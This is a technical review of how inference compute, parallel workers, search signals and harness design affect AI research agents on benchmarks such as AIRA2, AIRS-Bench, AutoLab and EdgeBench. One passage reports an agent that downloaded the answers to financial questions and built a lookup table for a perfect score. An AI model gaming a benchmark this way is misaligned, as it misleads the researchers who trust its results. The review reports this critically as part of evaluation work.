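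The percentages are more useful for estimating costs than for explaining what caused the gains. Without reinforcement learning, the older model probably couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so the 28-point gain needed both the training and the tokens. Ord agrees and describes the training as teaching the model to use longer chains. He also cites an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, who attributed about half of the gains to training and half to longer thinking. They compared the older model with Sonnet 3.7 with thinking turned off, but even then Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much. All of this evidence comes from one pair of models and depends on a guess about how they are related.

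Ord (2025) concluded in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that more reinforcement learning is a poor way to improve models. The argument starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in thinking raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the gain from training was roughly half as large, training would need about 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking.

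Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of those charts, that the charts contain only a few points, and that training methods have probably improved since. The best recipe in the study by Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at much smaller scales than OpenAI's. Epoch AI's reply accepts that reinforcement learning makes harder tasks possible mainly through longer reasoning chains. It also cites many of the tasks used by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, as examples of work that earlier models could not do however long they thought.

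Its main objection is that high costs don't last. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, or about fivefold at an annual rate. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold per year. At that rate, the imagined $450 paper would cost $45 to $90 a year later.

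Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) reached the same range in *The Price of Progress*, using the historical cost of running benchmarks. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed about a threefold annual fall in cost to better algorithms. Both estimates use the cost of a result, which is a better measure than the price per token. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, but a tenfold fall in price saves nothing if the model also writes ten times as many tokens.

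The price of a fixed benchmark score may fall faster than the price of useful research. Epoch AI notes that small models trained on the output of large ones do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Someone who needs this year's best model also doesn't benefit when last year's capability gets cheaper. So Ord's claim about costs at the frontier and Epoch AI's claim about the price of a fixed level of performance can both be true.

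Whether frontier models are becoming less affordable depends on what their cost is compared with. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length, in human working time, of tasks it completes half the time. A longer task uses more tokens, just as it takes a person more hours. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the AI safety group Redwood Research therefore counts only a rise in cost relative to a human's as inference scaling. It found no such rise across successive frontier models at their own time horizons. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months. Ord had found moderate evidence, in the same kind of data, that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

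The Redwood result is strong evidence that rising costs alone don't explain recent progress on METR's tasks. It applies less certainly to research papers, because the cost of equivalent human work is hard to define and experiments add to the cost of the model's thinking.

### The acceleration since April 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which pools many benchmarks. Using data to December 2025, it found that this score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The *Nature* plot of paper scores uses a single straight line for July 2023 to July 2025, but if research quality follows general capability, the slope should have changed during that period.

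Reasoning models probably explain a good part of the acceleration. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, five months after the estimated break, but a break estimated from a small number of record-setting models could easily be off by that much. The faster growth has also lasted too long to be a single jump, since later Epoch AI data show about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. If reasoning training is the cause, it must have kept improving, through more compute, better methods or longer thinking. Measuring the index with thinking turned off, or with output limited to a fixed number of tokens, would show how much of the growth remains without longer thinking.

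How long the growth can continue depends on its cause. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord estimated in February 2026 that reinforcement-learning compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and perhaps tenfold again after that. If each new generation of models increased it as much as o3 did over o1, two generations would use up that room for growth. He expected a slight slowdown during 2026, but the index doesn't show one through September. Once reinforcement learning makes up most of the training bill, though, each further tenfold increase will raise the total cost nearly tenfold, as it already does in pretraining.

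## Search over experiments, parallel agents and longer runs

Longer thinking improves a single attempt. A harness can also use inference-time compute to make more attempts, by running several copies of a model in parallel or letting one run for days, and keep the best result. Both methods need a search signal to identify the best result, and a poor signal can waste most of the extra compute.

### Repeated attempts with an imperfect checker

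If a model solves a research problem on 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the pass@k formula gives a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 99.4% chance in 100. But the system still has to identify a successful attempt, and in research the checker usually accepts some wrong answers.

Let the checker pass every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones, and let the system keep trying until something passes. On each attempt, the chance of a correct answer that passes is p, and the chance of a wrong answer that passes is (1 − p)f. With unlimited attempts, the accepted answer is therefore right with probability

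$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

| Attempts allowed | p = 5%, perfect checker | p = 5%, f = 10% | p = 10%, f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 27% | 46% |
| 100 | 99% | 34% | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 34% | 53% |

With the imperfect checker, nearly all of the benefit comes from the first few dozen attempts. After that, only a better model or a better checker helps. A model with double the p raises the cap from 34% to 53%, and a checker that cuts f from 10% to 1% raises it to 84%.

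A checker that passes a tenth of wrong answers multiplies the odds of being right by ten, so odds of 1 to 19 become 10 to 19, and odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 9. If two models use the same checker, the better model's odds stay the same multiple of the other's, however often both try. This assumes that f is the same for both, which may not hold, since a stronger model's wrong answers could be more convincing.

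Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, measured how much accuracy a system loses by choosing the wrong answer from several attempts. They used 100 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The open model GLM-4.5 answered 16% of them correctly with one attempt and 67% at least once in 32 attempts, but the most common of its 32 answers was right only 40.8% of the time. If every question had the same 16% chance of being answered correctly, the model would have answered 99.6% of them at least once in 32 attempts, so some questions must be far harder for it than others.

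Checking answers raised accuracy more than making further attempts did. Going from 8 attempts to 32 took about 560 more tool calls and raised the accuracy of the most common answer from 35.7% to 40.8%. When GLM-4.5 instead checked its first eight answers with new searches, accuracy reached 45% with about 100 extra calls. Making a single run longer by telling the model to keep searching after its first answer raised accuracy from 19% to 27%, but repeating the instruction too often lowered it.

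GLM-4.5 needed about 75 tool calls to find an answer on BrowseComp but only 18 to check one. Checking is usually harder in research, because finding out whether an idea works means running the experiment.

### The AI Scientist's search budget

In the template-free version of The AI Scientist, each node of the search tree is one experiment, with its program, results, figures and any error message. The system extends several nodes at a time. With a fixed probability, it picks a failed node and tries to debug it. Otherwise, GPT-4o picks the most promising working node based on metrics, training curves and plots. Each new stage starts from a single node chosen at the end of the previous one, so a bad choice affects every later stage.

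Yamada and colleagues tested whether a larger search gives better papers by comparing Automated Reviewer scores at four search budgets. Scores were higher with more nodes, but the gain was less than one point on the ten-point scale, since the plot's vertical axis runs from 3.2 to 4.0.

Yamada and colleagues say in the supplement that they made the smaller budgets by taking only the first k nodes of the main experimental stage, choosing the best of those, and allowing k more nodes for the ablations, with k equal to 2, 4 or 8. The fourth budget is presumably the full 16. If so, the largest search had eight times as many nodes as the smallest in these two stages, and the same number in the earlier stages.

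A larger budget k gives the system both more main experiments to choose from and more ablations to report. The papers might score higher because the search found a better result, or because they contain more supporting experiments around a similar result. Varying the number of main experiments and the number of ablations separately would show which.

Each point is based on 30 reviews of only six papers. If the five reviews of each paper agreed perfectly, the true standard error would be √5 (about 2.2) times the one calculated by treating all 30 scores as independent. So the experiment supports the claim that search helps The AI Scientist, but it is too small to show how quickly the benefit declines.

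### Meta's AIRA2

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) gives much more detailed evidence, from 30 Kaggle competitions. Its system keeps a growing list of candidate solutions and has eight workers improve them in parallel, each with its own H200 processor. A worker that finishes gets a new task without waiting for the others, which matters because an experiment can take anywhere from minutes to nine hours.

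The system picks the next solution to improve at random, favoring higher-ranked ones. From a list of n solutions, it picks the one ranked r with probability proportional to (n − r + 1)^5. With ten solutions, it picks the best one 45% of the time, the second-best 27%, and any of the bottom five 2%. In 15% of cases, a worker agent gets two solutions to combine. Each worker reasons, runs code, reads the output and repeats until it has something to submit.

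For example, this helped in a competition on predicting magnetic interactions between atoms. One worker added a second prediction task to a promising solution, and the score dropped. The next worker read the logs, noticed that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed, and trained a larger model for longer. That result was good enough for a bronze medal. Combining it with a data-processing step from a much weaker solution led to silver and then gold.

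The other main part of AIRA2 is its search signal, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues call hidden consistent evaluation. The harness splits the labelled data once, before the search starts. Workers train on 80% of it. The harness scores every candidate on another 10%, whose labels the workers never see, and uses these scores to guide the search. It keeps the last 10% to choose the final submission. In many earlier systems, each agent made its own split and reported its own score.

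The team ran each configuration three times per competition, for 72 hours each time. These are the average percentile ranks, with standard errors of roughly 3 to 4 points:

| Configuration | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, eight workers | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, eight workers | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3.0, four workers | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
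| Gemini 3.0, one worker | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 3.0, eight workers, one model call per change instead of an agent | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.0, eight workers, no shared solutions | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 3.0, eight workers, no hidden evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Going from one worker to four added about 14 points at 24 hours, but going from four to eight added almost nothing at either 24 or 72 hours.

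The benefit of extra workers also depended on sharing. Without sharing, eight workers started each attempt from scratch, and the harness kept the best result. This best-of-K method did well in the first hours and then stalled near 65, about where a single worker that built on its own earlier solutions ended up. The seven extra processors sped up the search but hardly improved the final quality.

Replacing the agents with single model calls lowered performance by 5.5 points at 3 hours but only 2.3 points at 72 hours. An agent can fix a bug within one attempt, while the simpler version passes the error message on to a later attempt, so it reaches similar results more slowly.

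Much of AIRA2's lead over rival systems comes from using more hardware. After 24 hours with Gemini 3.1, it scored 81.5, against 72.7 for CobraAgent, the strongest rival. But AIRA2 used eight processors, while CobraAgent used one. After 3 hours, when AIRA2 had used the same 24 processor-hours as CobraAgent's full run, it scored 71.7. The backbones were also similar, since CobraAgent ran on a mix of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash.

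### Why the search signal matters so much

Removing the hidden evaluation lowered AIRA2's score at 72 hours more than any other change. Without it, the score stopped rising after 24 hours, and eight workers scored 56.3 at 72 hours, compared with 63.5 for one worker with it.

This is partly because a long search selects for lucky scores. Suppose every candidate's true score is at the 70th percentile, but each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 10 candidates will then seem to score about 73, and the best of 100 about 75. If a worker then finds a solution with a true score of 73, it will usually score below 75, and the search will discard it. The longer the search has run, the larger an improvement has to be for the search to keep it.

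A fixed split reduces this noise. If every candidate is scored on the same test cases, an easy set raises all the scores together and doesn't change the ranking. When each agent draws its own split, an agent can rank first because its test cases were easier.

Bugs can do more harm than noise. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an agent that compared text labels with numerical ones, so the scoring function returned an error of zero whatever the model predicted. A search that ranks solutions by this score will keep that one as its best for the rest of the run.

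Earlier researchers blamed the decline in long runs on overfitting, in which a search gradually adapts to the particular data that guide it. AIRA2's results suggest that noise was the larger problem. Choosing the final solution by the search score worked almost as well as choosing it by the score on the untouched 10%, and test performance kept rising either way. Overfitting could still appear in longer runs. Even with hidden evaluation, the system scored about 4 points lower than it would have if it had always submitted the candidate that did best on the real test.

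Even when the labels are hidden, an agent may be able to find the answers on the internet. The team also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks taken from recent machine-learning papers, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found that only six of those wins were clean. On a set of financial questions, the agent had downloaded the answers and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score. Solutions to old Kaggle competitions are also public, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues accept that a longer search may help partly by giving the model more chances to remember one.

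### Swapping the backbone

The first two rows of the AIRA2 table are close to the experiment missing from the *Nature* plot. Only the backbone changed, from Gemini 3.0 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the harness, competitions and number of workers stayed the same. AIRA2 reached 71.7 in 3 hours with the newer model and 71.8 in 24 hours with the older one, so the update cut the time needed for about the same score by a factor of eight.

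| Time | Gemini 3.0 | Gemini 3.1 | Lead in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 71.7 | 11.8 | 1.70 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 81.5 | 9.7 | 1.73 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 83.1 | 7.1 | 1.55 |

The last column compares the models using P/(100 − P), the odds that a solution beats a randomly chosen human entrant. The newer model's odds stay about 1.5 to 1.7 times the older model's, with a slight fall at the end. Its lead in points shrinks by 40%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the choice of model matters less in longer runs, because both scores are approaching the limit of 100, where each point is harder to gain.

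This resembles the repeated-attempts model, in which the same checker multiplies both models' odds equally. The resemblance is loose, because a percentile rank averaged over 30 competitions isn't the success rate of a single attempt. The ratios are also uncertain, since the lead at 72 hours is only about one and a half standard errors, assuming the two averages are independent. Comparing the models competition by competition would probably be more precise.

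The newer model's gains also varied by competition, which the average doesn't show. After 72 hours with Gemini 3.0, AIRA2 was at or above the 97th percentile in 13 competitions, where a better model can add almost nothing, and below the 40th in seven. Gemini 3.1 did little for some of those seven. In a contest on classifying brain activity, for example, Gemini 3.0 finished at the 32nd percentile and Gemini 3.1 at the 28th. The large gains came in competitions between these two groups. In the contest on magnetic interactions, Gemini 3.1 reached the 95th percentile within 3 hours, while Gemini 3.0 reached the 78th in 72 hours.

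Hambardzumyan and colleagues summarise the effect of workers and time with a formula:

$$P(N,t)=100\cdot\frac{g}{g+1},\qquad g=\alpha\,\log(\gamma t+1)\,\log(\beta N+1)$$

P is the percentile rank, N the number of workers and t the time in hours. Rearranging the first part gives g = P/(100 − P), so g is the odds from the last table. α scales the odds, γ controls how they grow with time, and β controls how they grow with the number of workers. For Gemini 3.0 the team found α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854, with an R² of 0.98. They don't give the base of the logarithms, but base 10 reproduces their results. Natural logarithms would predict a percentile rank of about 89 instead of 60 for eight workers at 3 hours.

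For the new backbone, they kept β, on the theory that it belongs to the harness and not to the model. They refitted α and γ on Gemini 3.1 runs with one and two workers, which gave 2.673 and 0.481, and predicted the runs with eight. They report a typical error of 3.6 points and conclude that the law transfers across models. Putting the constants into the formula gives a more mixed result:

| Time, eight workers | Gemini 3.0, observed | Formula | Gemini 3.1, observed | Recalibrated formula |
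|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 59.6 | 71.7 | 62.4 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 73.8 | 81.5 | 82.5 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 78.0 | 83.1 | 86.9 |

The recalibrated formula is over 9 points too low at 3 hours and nearly 4 too high at 72. It implies that the odds grow fourfold between those times, but they grew only 1.9-fold. The team attribute the smaller γ to Gemini 3.1 improving quickly in the first hours and then levelling off. The eight-worker runs did follow that pattern, but a smaller γ in this formula puts more of the growth later. Runs with one or two workers may follow a different course over time from runs with eight.

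The error matters in practice because γ also affects how the formula divides processor-hours between the number of workers and the length of the run. For C processor-hours, the formula's optimum is about √(γC/β) workers. For a full run of 576 processor-hours, this is 18 workers for 32 hours with Gemini 3.0, but 8 workers for 72 hours with Gemini 3.1. The second recommendation relies on the least accurate part of the fit. Even for Gemini 3.0, the formula predicts a gain of about 4 points from doubling four workers to eight at 24 hours, but the measured gain was 0.6 points.

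The transfer is also narrow, because at most the effect of adding workers carries over. The team predicted how Gemini 3.1 would do with more workers after measuring it with fewer. The formula can't predict how good a new model will be before anyone has run it, since α and γ have to come from that model's own runs.

Extrapolating in time is even riskier. With eight workers, the formula for Gemini 3.0 predicts a score of 83.1, the newer model's final score, after about 550 hours, and a score of 90 after about 26 years. The formula also has a built-in limit of 100, which its predictions eventually approach, but the data offer little support for that limit. For example, in a competition on detecting toxic comments, Gemini 3.0 scored 8.1 after 3 hours and 8.4 after 72 hours.

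### Choosing experiments before running them

AIRA2 runs every candidate a worker submits. Since language models can write programs much faster than processors can test them, a system could instead write many candidates and run only the most promising. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Research Preference Models*, using AIRA-dojo, a predecessor of AIRA2, with the hidden evaluation added.

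At each step, Qwen3.6-27B wrote 15 candidate changes. The same model, given different instructions, then served as a research preference model and compared the candidates in pairs in a knockout tournament. Only the winner ran in full. The preference model received the candidates' code, along with earlier solutions and their scores. In a second version, it could also run five-minute pilot experiments before choosing, for instance on part of the data.

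Foster and colleagues ran this ten times on each of the 20 AIRS-Bench tasks, with 24 hours on one H200 processor per run. The score is 0 for the worst result any agent had obtained on a task and 1 for the best published result.

| How the system picks among the 15 candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Preference model, reading only | 0.711 |
| Preference model with pilot experiments | 0.729 |
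| Running all 15 and taking the best validation score, with only the winner's time counted | 0.748 |
| The same, with the real test score | 0.759 |

Both preference models reached the random version's final score in about 15 hours instead of 24. The pilot experiments took time early on but made up for it by the end. A run with a preference model beat a run without one about 59% of the time, but neither advantage is certain, because the lower end of the 95% interval was just above 50% for both models.

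The fourth row shows the effect of near-perfect selection among 15 candidates, which would be impractical for a real system. It would have raised the score by only 0.064, and the pilot experiments captured 70% of that gain. With this backbone and search method, closing most of the remaining gap to the best published results would require better candidates. Their quality depends on the model that writes them, so better selection can make up for a weaker backbone only to a limited extent.

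A stronger model might also be a better judge of candidates, but the evidence for this is weak. The team assembled 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier runs and asked models which candidate in each pair had led to the better result. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored between 64.7% and 67.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The differences between them are small enough to be chance. Letting GPT-5 run five-minute pilots raised its accuracy to 78.5%, and four hours raised it only to 84.0%.

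Small differences in comparison accuracy matter in a tournament. If the best of 15 candidates has to win four comparisons, it survives about 20% of the time at 67% accuracy and 38% at 78.5%. The calculation assumes all comparisons are equally hard, but it shows why a short experiment can be worth running.

The three models differed little on this test, even though AI systems in *TasteVal* quickly became much more efficient at choosing and interpreting experiments. The two tests measure different skills, and guessing from code which of two programs will do better may depend mostly on details that nobody can foresee without running the programs.

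### Searching for trading signals

A search can also find a pattern that exists only in the data it used. Finance is a good place to study this, because anyone who tests enough trading rules on old prices will find one that would have made money. Deng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From Search to Research*, gave agents 50 ideas from research reports on the Chinese stock market. The agents had to turn each idea into a factor, a formula that ranks shares by expected return. They could test their factors on data from 2013 to June 2024. After every round, the harness saved the current factor and scored it on data from July 2024 to July 2026, and the agents never saw those scores.

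Nine models worked in the same harness, Claude Code, for ten rounds per task, with five repeats. The overall score combines the factor's Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk), how consistently it orders shares, and how faithful it stays to the original idea. These are five of the nine:

| Model | 3 rounds | 6 rounds | 10 rounds | Cost per task at 10 rounds (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.5 | 87.7 | 92.5 | 116.94 |
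| GLM-5.3 | 67.2 | 83.1 | 92.7 | 39.61 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65.4 | 73.5 | 83.4 | 3.25 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 37.4 | 45.3 | 56.0 | 55.86 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 13.02 |

All nine models scored higher after ten rounds than after three on data they hadn't searched, so the gains aren't just overfitting. But for the oldest model, DeepSeek V3.1, the overall score stayed flat after round 6 and the Sharpe ratio on the held-out data fell from 1.17 to 1.05, even though the agent was still choosing what looked best on the data it had searched.

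Between rounds 6 and 10, the factors from seven of the nine models became less faithful to the original idea, according to a language model that audited them, even though Sharpe ratios rose for eight of the nine. Measuring only returns would miss this drift. The held-out period is also an imperfect test, because the newest models' training data probably included some financial news from it.

Among the eight models with a score on a general capability index, the ranking by capability exactly matched the ranking by Sharpe ratio after three rounds. The rank correlation between capability and the gain from further rounds was only 0.48, which could easily be chance with eight models.

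Deng and colleagues also had models continue each other's work. GLM-5.3 scored 92.7 alone and Qwen3.7-Plus scored 51.1. When GLM-5.3 did the first three rounds and Qwen the other seven, the result was 76.4, and in the reverse order it was 72.3. The team stress the value of a good start, and using GLM-5.3 for the first three rounds did give a slightly higher score than using it for the last seven. But both combinations scored at least 16 points below GLM-5.3 alone. Someone who upgrades only one of the models in a workflow might therefore get only part of the benefit, as might have happened in the *Nature* comparison if Yamada's team changed only the code writer.

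Five separate searches of two rounds each beat one search of ten rounds by 5 to 6 points for all three models tested. In AIRA2, separate searches eventually stalled. The results probably differ because of scale, since AIRA2's separate searches also did well early on, reaching 54.7 in 3 hours, compared with 41.3 for a single worker. A few fresh starts protect against a poor first idea, but after many of them, the next is unlikely to be much better, and building on earlier results helps more.

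The team fitted a law to these results as well, for the eight models with a capability score:

$$\hat{Q} = 26.383 + 0.430\,C^{*} - 25.588\,b^{-0.020}$$

Q̂ is the predicted Sharpe ratio, b the number of rounds, and C* the capability index in standard deviations from the average. Within the measured range, one standard deviation of capability, or about 10.6 points on the index, raises the predicted Sharpe ratio as much as going from 3 rounds to about 7. When the team predicted each model's Sharpe ratio from the other seven models, the typical error was 0.19, about a third of the average gain from round 3 to round 10.

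The formula breaks down outside that range. As b grows, the last term approaches zero, so the formula predicts that an average model would eventually reach a Sharpe ratio of about 26, ten times the best average in the study. A logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling, fits the same data equally well. Ten rounds are enough to show that returns diminish, but too few to show where gains would stop.

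## Whether stronger models gain more from extra compute and better harnesses

A team that wants better results from an AI-scientist workflow can switch to a stronger model, give its current model more compute, or improve the harness. Model quality and compute could combine in three ways. Their effects might add, so that extra compute improves results by the same amount with any model. They might multiply, so that a stronger model gains more from the same extra compute. Or compute might substitute for model quality, so that a weaker model catches up if it runs for long enough. The same three possibilities apply to a better harness.

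A better base model could improve a long research run by more than its lead on ordinary benchmarks suggests if the gains from model strength multiply with those from extra compute and better harnesses. If extra compute and better harnesses instead substitute for model strength, much of that lead would disappear by the end of the run.

### Points and odds

Telling these possibilities apart takes at least four scores, from a weaker and a stronger model that each run with little compute and with a lot. Even then, the answer can depend on the unit. Suppose that extra compute triples the odds of success for any model:

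| Model | Success with little compute | With more compute | Gain in points | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 25% | 15 | 1:9 to 1:3 |
| Middling | 50% | 75% | 25 | 1:1 to 3:1 |
| Strong | 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 | 9:1 to 27:1 |

Measured in percentage points, the mid-strength model gains more than the weak one, as if extra compute or a better harness multiplied a model's ability. But the strong model gains least, as if they replaced ability. Measured in odds, all three models gain equally.

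Percentage points are the more useful measure for someone who pays for a hundred runs and wants to know how many more will succeed. Odds are more useful for judging whether a stronger model makes better use of compute, because they account for how little room success rates have to move near 0% and 100%. The two measures also give different pictures of real data. In AIRA2, the newer Gemini model's lead shrank in percentage points over a long run but changed much less in odds.

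Some differences in gains don't depend on the measurement scale. If one model gains nothing from a new harness and another gains something, rescaling the scores can't make their gains equal. The same is true if the new harness reverses the ranking of two models.

### How scores grow over long runs

*Long-Horizon Scaling*, by Zheng and colleagues, has the most detailed evidence on compute. It uses two benchmarks on which agents spend hours improving a solution. AutoLab's tasks include speeding up code for graphics processors, choosing fine-tuning data and simplifying programs without breaking them. EdgeBench's include formal proofs, games, packing and routing problems, and software projects. The analysis covers ten model versions and 71 tasks in ten categories, but each category has results from only four or five models.

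The method builds on the work of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who predicted agent scores from ordinary benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues reduced each model's scores on 29 outside benchmarks to five components. The first is roughly general strength, and the second contrasts skill at carrying out tasks with knowledge and reasoning. For each category, they then fitted one weighted sum of the components to predict a model's starting score and another to predict its growth. The two sums feed into a logistic power law:

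$$\frac{q(t)}{1-q(t)} = e^{A}\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{\kappa}$$

Here q(t) is a model's predicted average score after time t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and t₀ is the time of the first measurement. The left side is the score expressed as odds. A sets the odds at the first measurement and κ sets how fast they grow, so each doubling of time multiplies the odds by 2^κ. Two invented models with the same starting score can end up far apart:

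| Time | Score with κ = 0.2 | Score with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 2× | 33.0 | 39.4 |
| 4× | 36.1 | 49.6 |
| 8× | 39.4 | 59.9 |

If all models had the same κ, extra time would raise every model's odds by the same factor. Stronger models would gain more from extra time if models with a high A also had a high κ, and less if they had a low κ.

Zheng and colleagues found no single pattern in whether stronger models gain more, because starting scores and growth are associated with different abilities. On formal proofs, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started with similar scores and then diverged. The component that contrasts execution with knowledge and reasoning also has opposite signs for starting score and growth in this category, so models on one side of the contrast tended to start higher, while models on the other tended to grow faster.

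The two benchmarks also give different results on whether generally stronger models keep improving for longer. For each category, the team correlated the models' rank on each of the 29 benchmarks with how often the models still improved late in the run, then averaged the correlations. The average is negative in all four AutoLab categories (−0.05 to −0.36) and positive in all six EdgeBench categories (0.17 to 0.67). On AutoLab, the stronger models may have made nearly all their gains early. In system optimisation, for example, Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro had made at least 91% of their gains by 60% of the budget, compared with 71.5% for GLM 5.2. However, each category has only four or five models, so one unusual model can change a correlation a lot.

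### How well the formula predicts later scores

Zheng and colleagues fitted the formula to the early part of each run and predicted the rest. These are the typical errors in points, averaged over the ten categories:

| Method | Error on later scores |
|---|---|
| Repeating the last early score | 3.10 |
| A separate curve for each model, without benchmark scores | 2.52 |
| The formula with five components | 2.31 |
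| The formula, with the number of components chosen from early scores only | 2.43 to 2.49 |

The formula predicts later scores slightly better than repeating each model's last score, although repeating the last score worked better in two of the ten categories. Its advantage over fitting a separate curve to each model is even smaller. The five-component version also has an unfair advantage, because the team looked at errors on the later scores when choosing the number of components. When they chose the number from early scores alone, the error was almost the same as without any benchmark scores. Knowing a model's general abilities therefore added little to predictions based on its own early progress.

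The predictions also extend only a short way, from 60% of the time budget to 100% on AutoLab and from 8 hours to 12 on EdgeBench. Both are less than a doubling of time, so they can't show whether a model that leads after 12 hours would still lead after a week.

Some evidence supports using odds. In a version that used all 29 benchmarks directly, the logistic formula had an error of 2.50, versus 2.83 for a formula that adds the same number of points for every doubling of time. The logistic formula did better in eight of the ten categories.

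### Fewer models improve late in a run

The average score rose from 38.3 at the end of the first interval to 44.9 at the end of the last. But over the same intervals, the share of models that improved on a typical task fell from 83% to 48%, so by the end about half of the models were making no progress on such a task.

Part of this decline comes from how Zheng and colleagues divided the time. The first interval doubles the time spent, from 20% to 40% of the AutoLab budget and from 2 to 4 hours on EdgeBench. The last interval adds only 25% more time on AutoLab and 20% more on EdgeBench. If 83% of models improve over one doubling, and the chance of improving per doubling stays constant, only about 40% should improve over the last interval, slightly below the observed 48%. The decline is therefore consistent with steady returns to each doubling of time, although each extra hour brings fewer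 improvements.

Anyone who pays for compute by the hour can save money by stopping runs that have stalled. One stopping rule predicts, at each checkpoint, how much a run would gain in the next interval and in all the time remaining, and stops the run if neither gain is worth the cost of the compute. In tests on recorded runs, with the rule trained only on other models' histories, it saved 33% of the time on AutoLab for a loss of 1.5 points and 31% on EdgeBench for a loss of 1.2. When the rule saved half the time on AutoLab, it kept 90.5% of the full score, whereas stopping every run at the same point kept 77.1%. This suggests that some patterns of progress carry over to models outside the rule's training data, as long as the rule has data from the start of each run.

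### Longer runs without a checker

On AutoLab and EdgeBench, a longer run can't lower the score, because the analysis keeps the best verified solution so far. An agent that interprets an experiment or reviews the literature has no such protection and may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on search, coding, reasoning and tool use, and ran five of them at increasing conversation lengths. Whenever an agent tried to finish before the conversation reached a set number of tokens, the harness prompted it to keep working. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and for some models and tasks it fell from the start.

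The team followed individual problems and found that the same model could solve a problem at one length, fail at the next and solve it again later. They suggest that a long history interferes with reasoning that was correct earlier. Each length also began with a fresh attempt, so some of the changes are due to chance.

Running several attempts in parallel made at least one right answer more likely, but the agents often failed to choose it. This is the problem of an imperfect checker again, which Li and colleagues call the verification gap.

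These results probably understate what extra time could do. Once an agent has found the right answer, continuing can only make its answer worse, and a sensible harness would let it stop. Models newer than the 2025 ones tested may also handle long histories better. Accuracy levelled off at different points for different models and types of task, so one model's time curve may not apply to another.

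### Harnesses that change the ranking

Li and colleagues also measured what happens when the harness offers more tools than a task needs. In the first setup, each agent had only the tools for its type of task. In the second, it had the tools for every type of task and had to choose among them. These are the average scores of four of the ten models:

| Model | Only the relevant tools | All tools | Relative change |
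|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.9 | 47.1 | −23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4 | 45.0 | −7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.4 | 32.4 | −27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9 | 37.0 | −10% |

GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 12.5 points to 2.1, and DeepSeek V3.2 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro. That reversal means the harness affected models differently, whatever unit is used to measure the effect. The extra tools sometimes helped. Sonnet's score on BrowseComp rose from 16.2 to 23.1, while GPT-5's fell from 45.0 to 27.4. Some models got better results from a tool meant for another task, such as a direct search of a model library, than from searching the web.

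A closer match to research work comes from Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*. Their 82 tasks are meant to be easy for a human research intern but hard for an agent. In one, the agent reviews a paper whose experimental results all end in the same digits, a sign that somebody made them up. The team tested 16 combinations of model and harness. Claude Code and Hermes Agent come with many built-in features, while Mini-SWE-Agent is deliberately minimal. These are the success rates of the models that ran in at least two harnesses:

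| Model | Claude Code | Hermes Agent | Mini-SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.2% | 64.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.3% | 61.4% | 59.8% |
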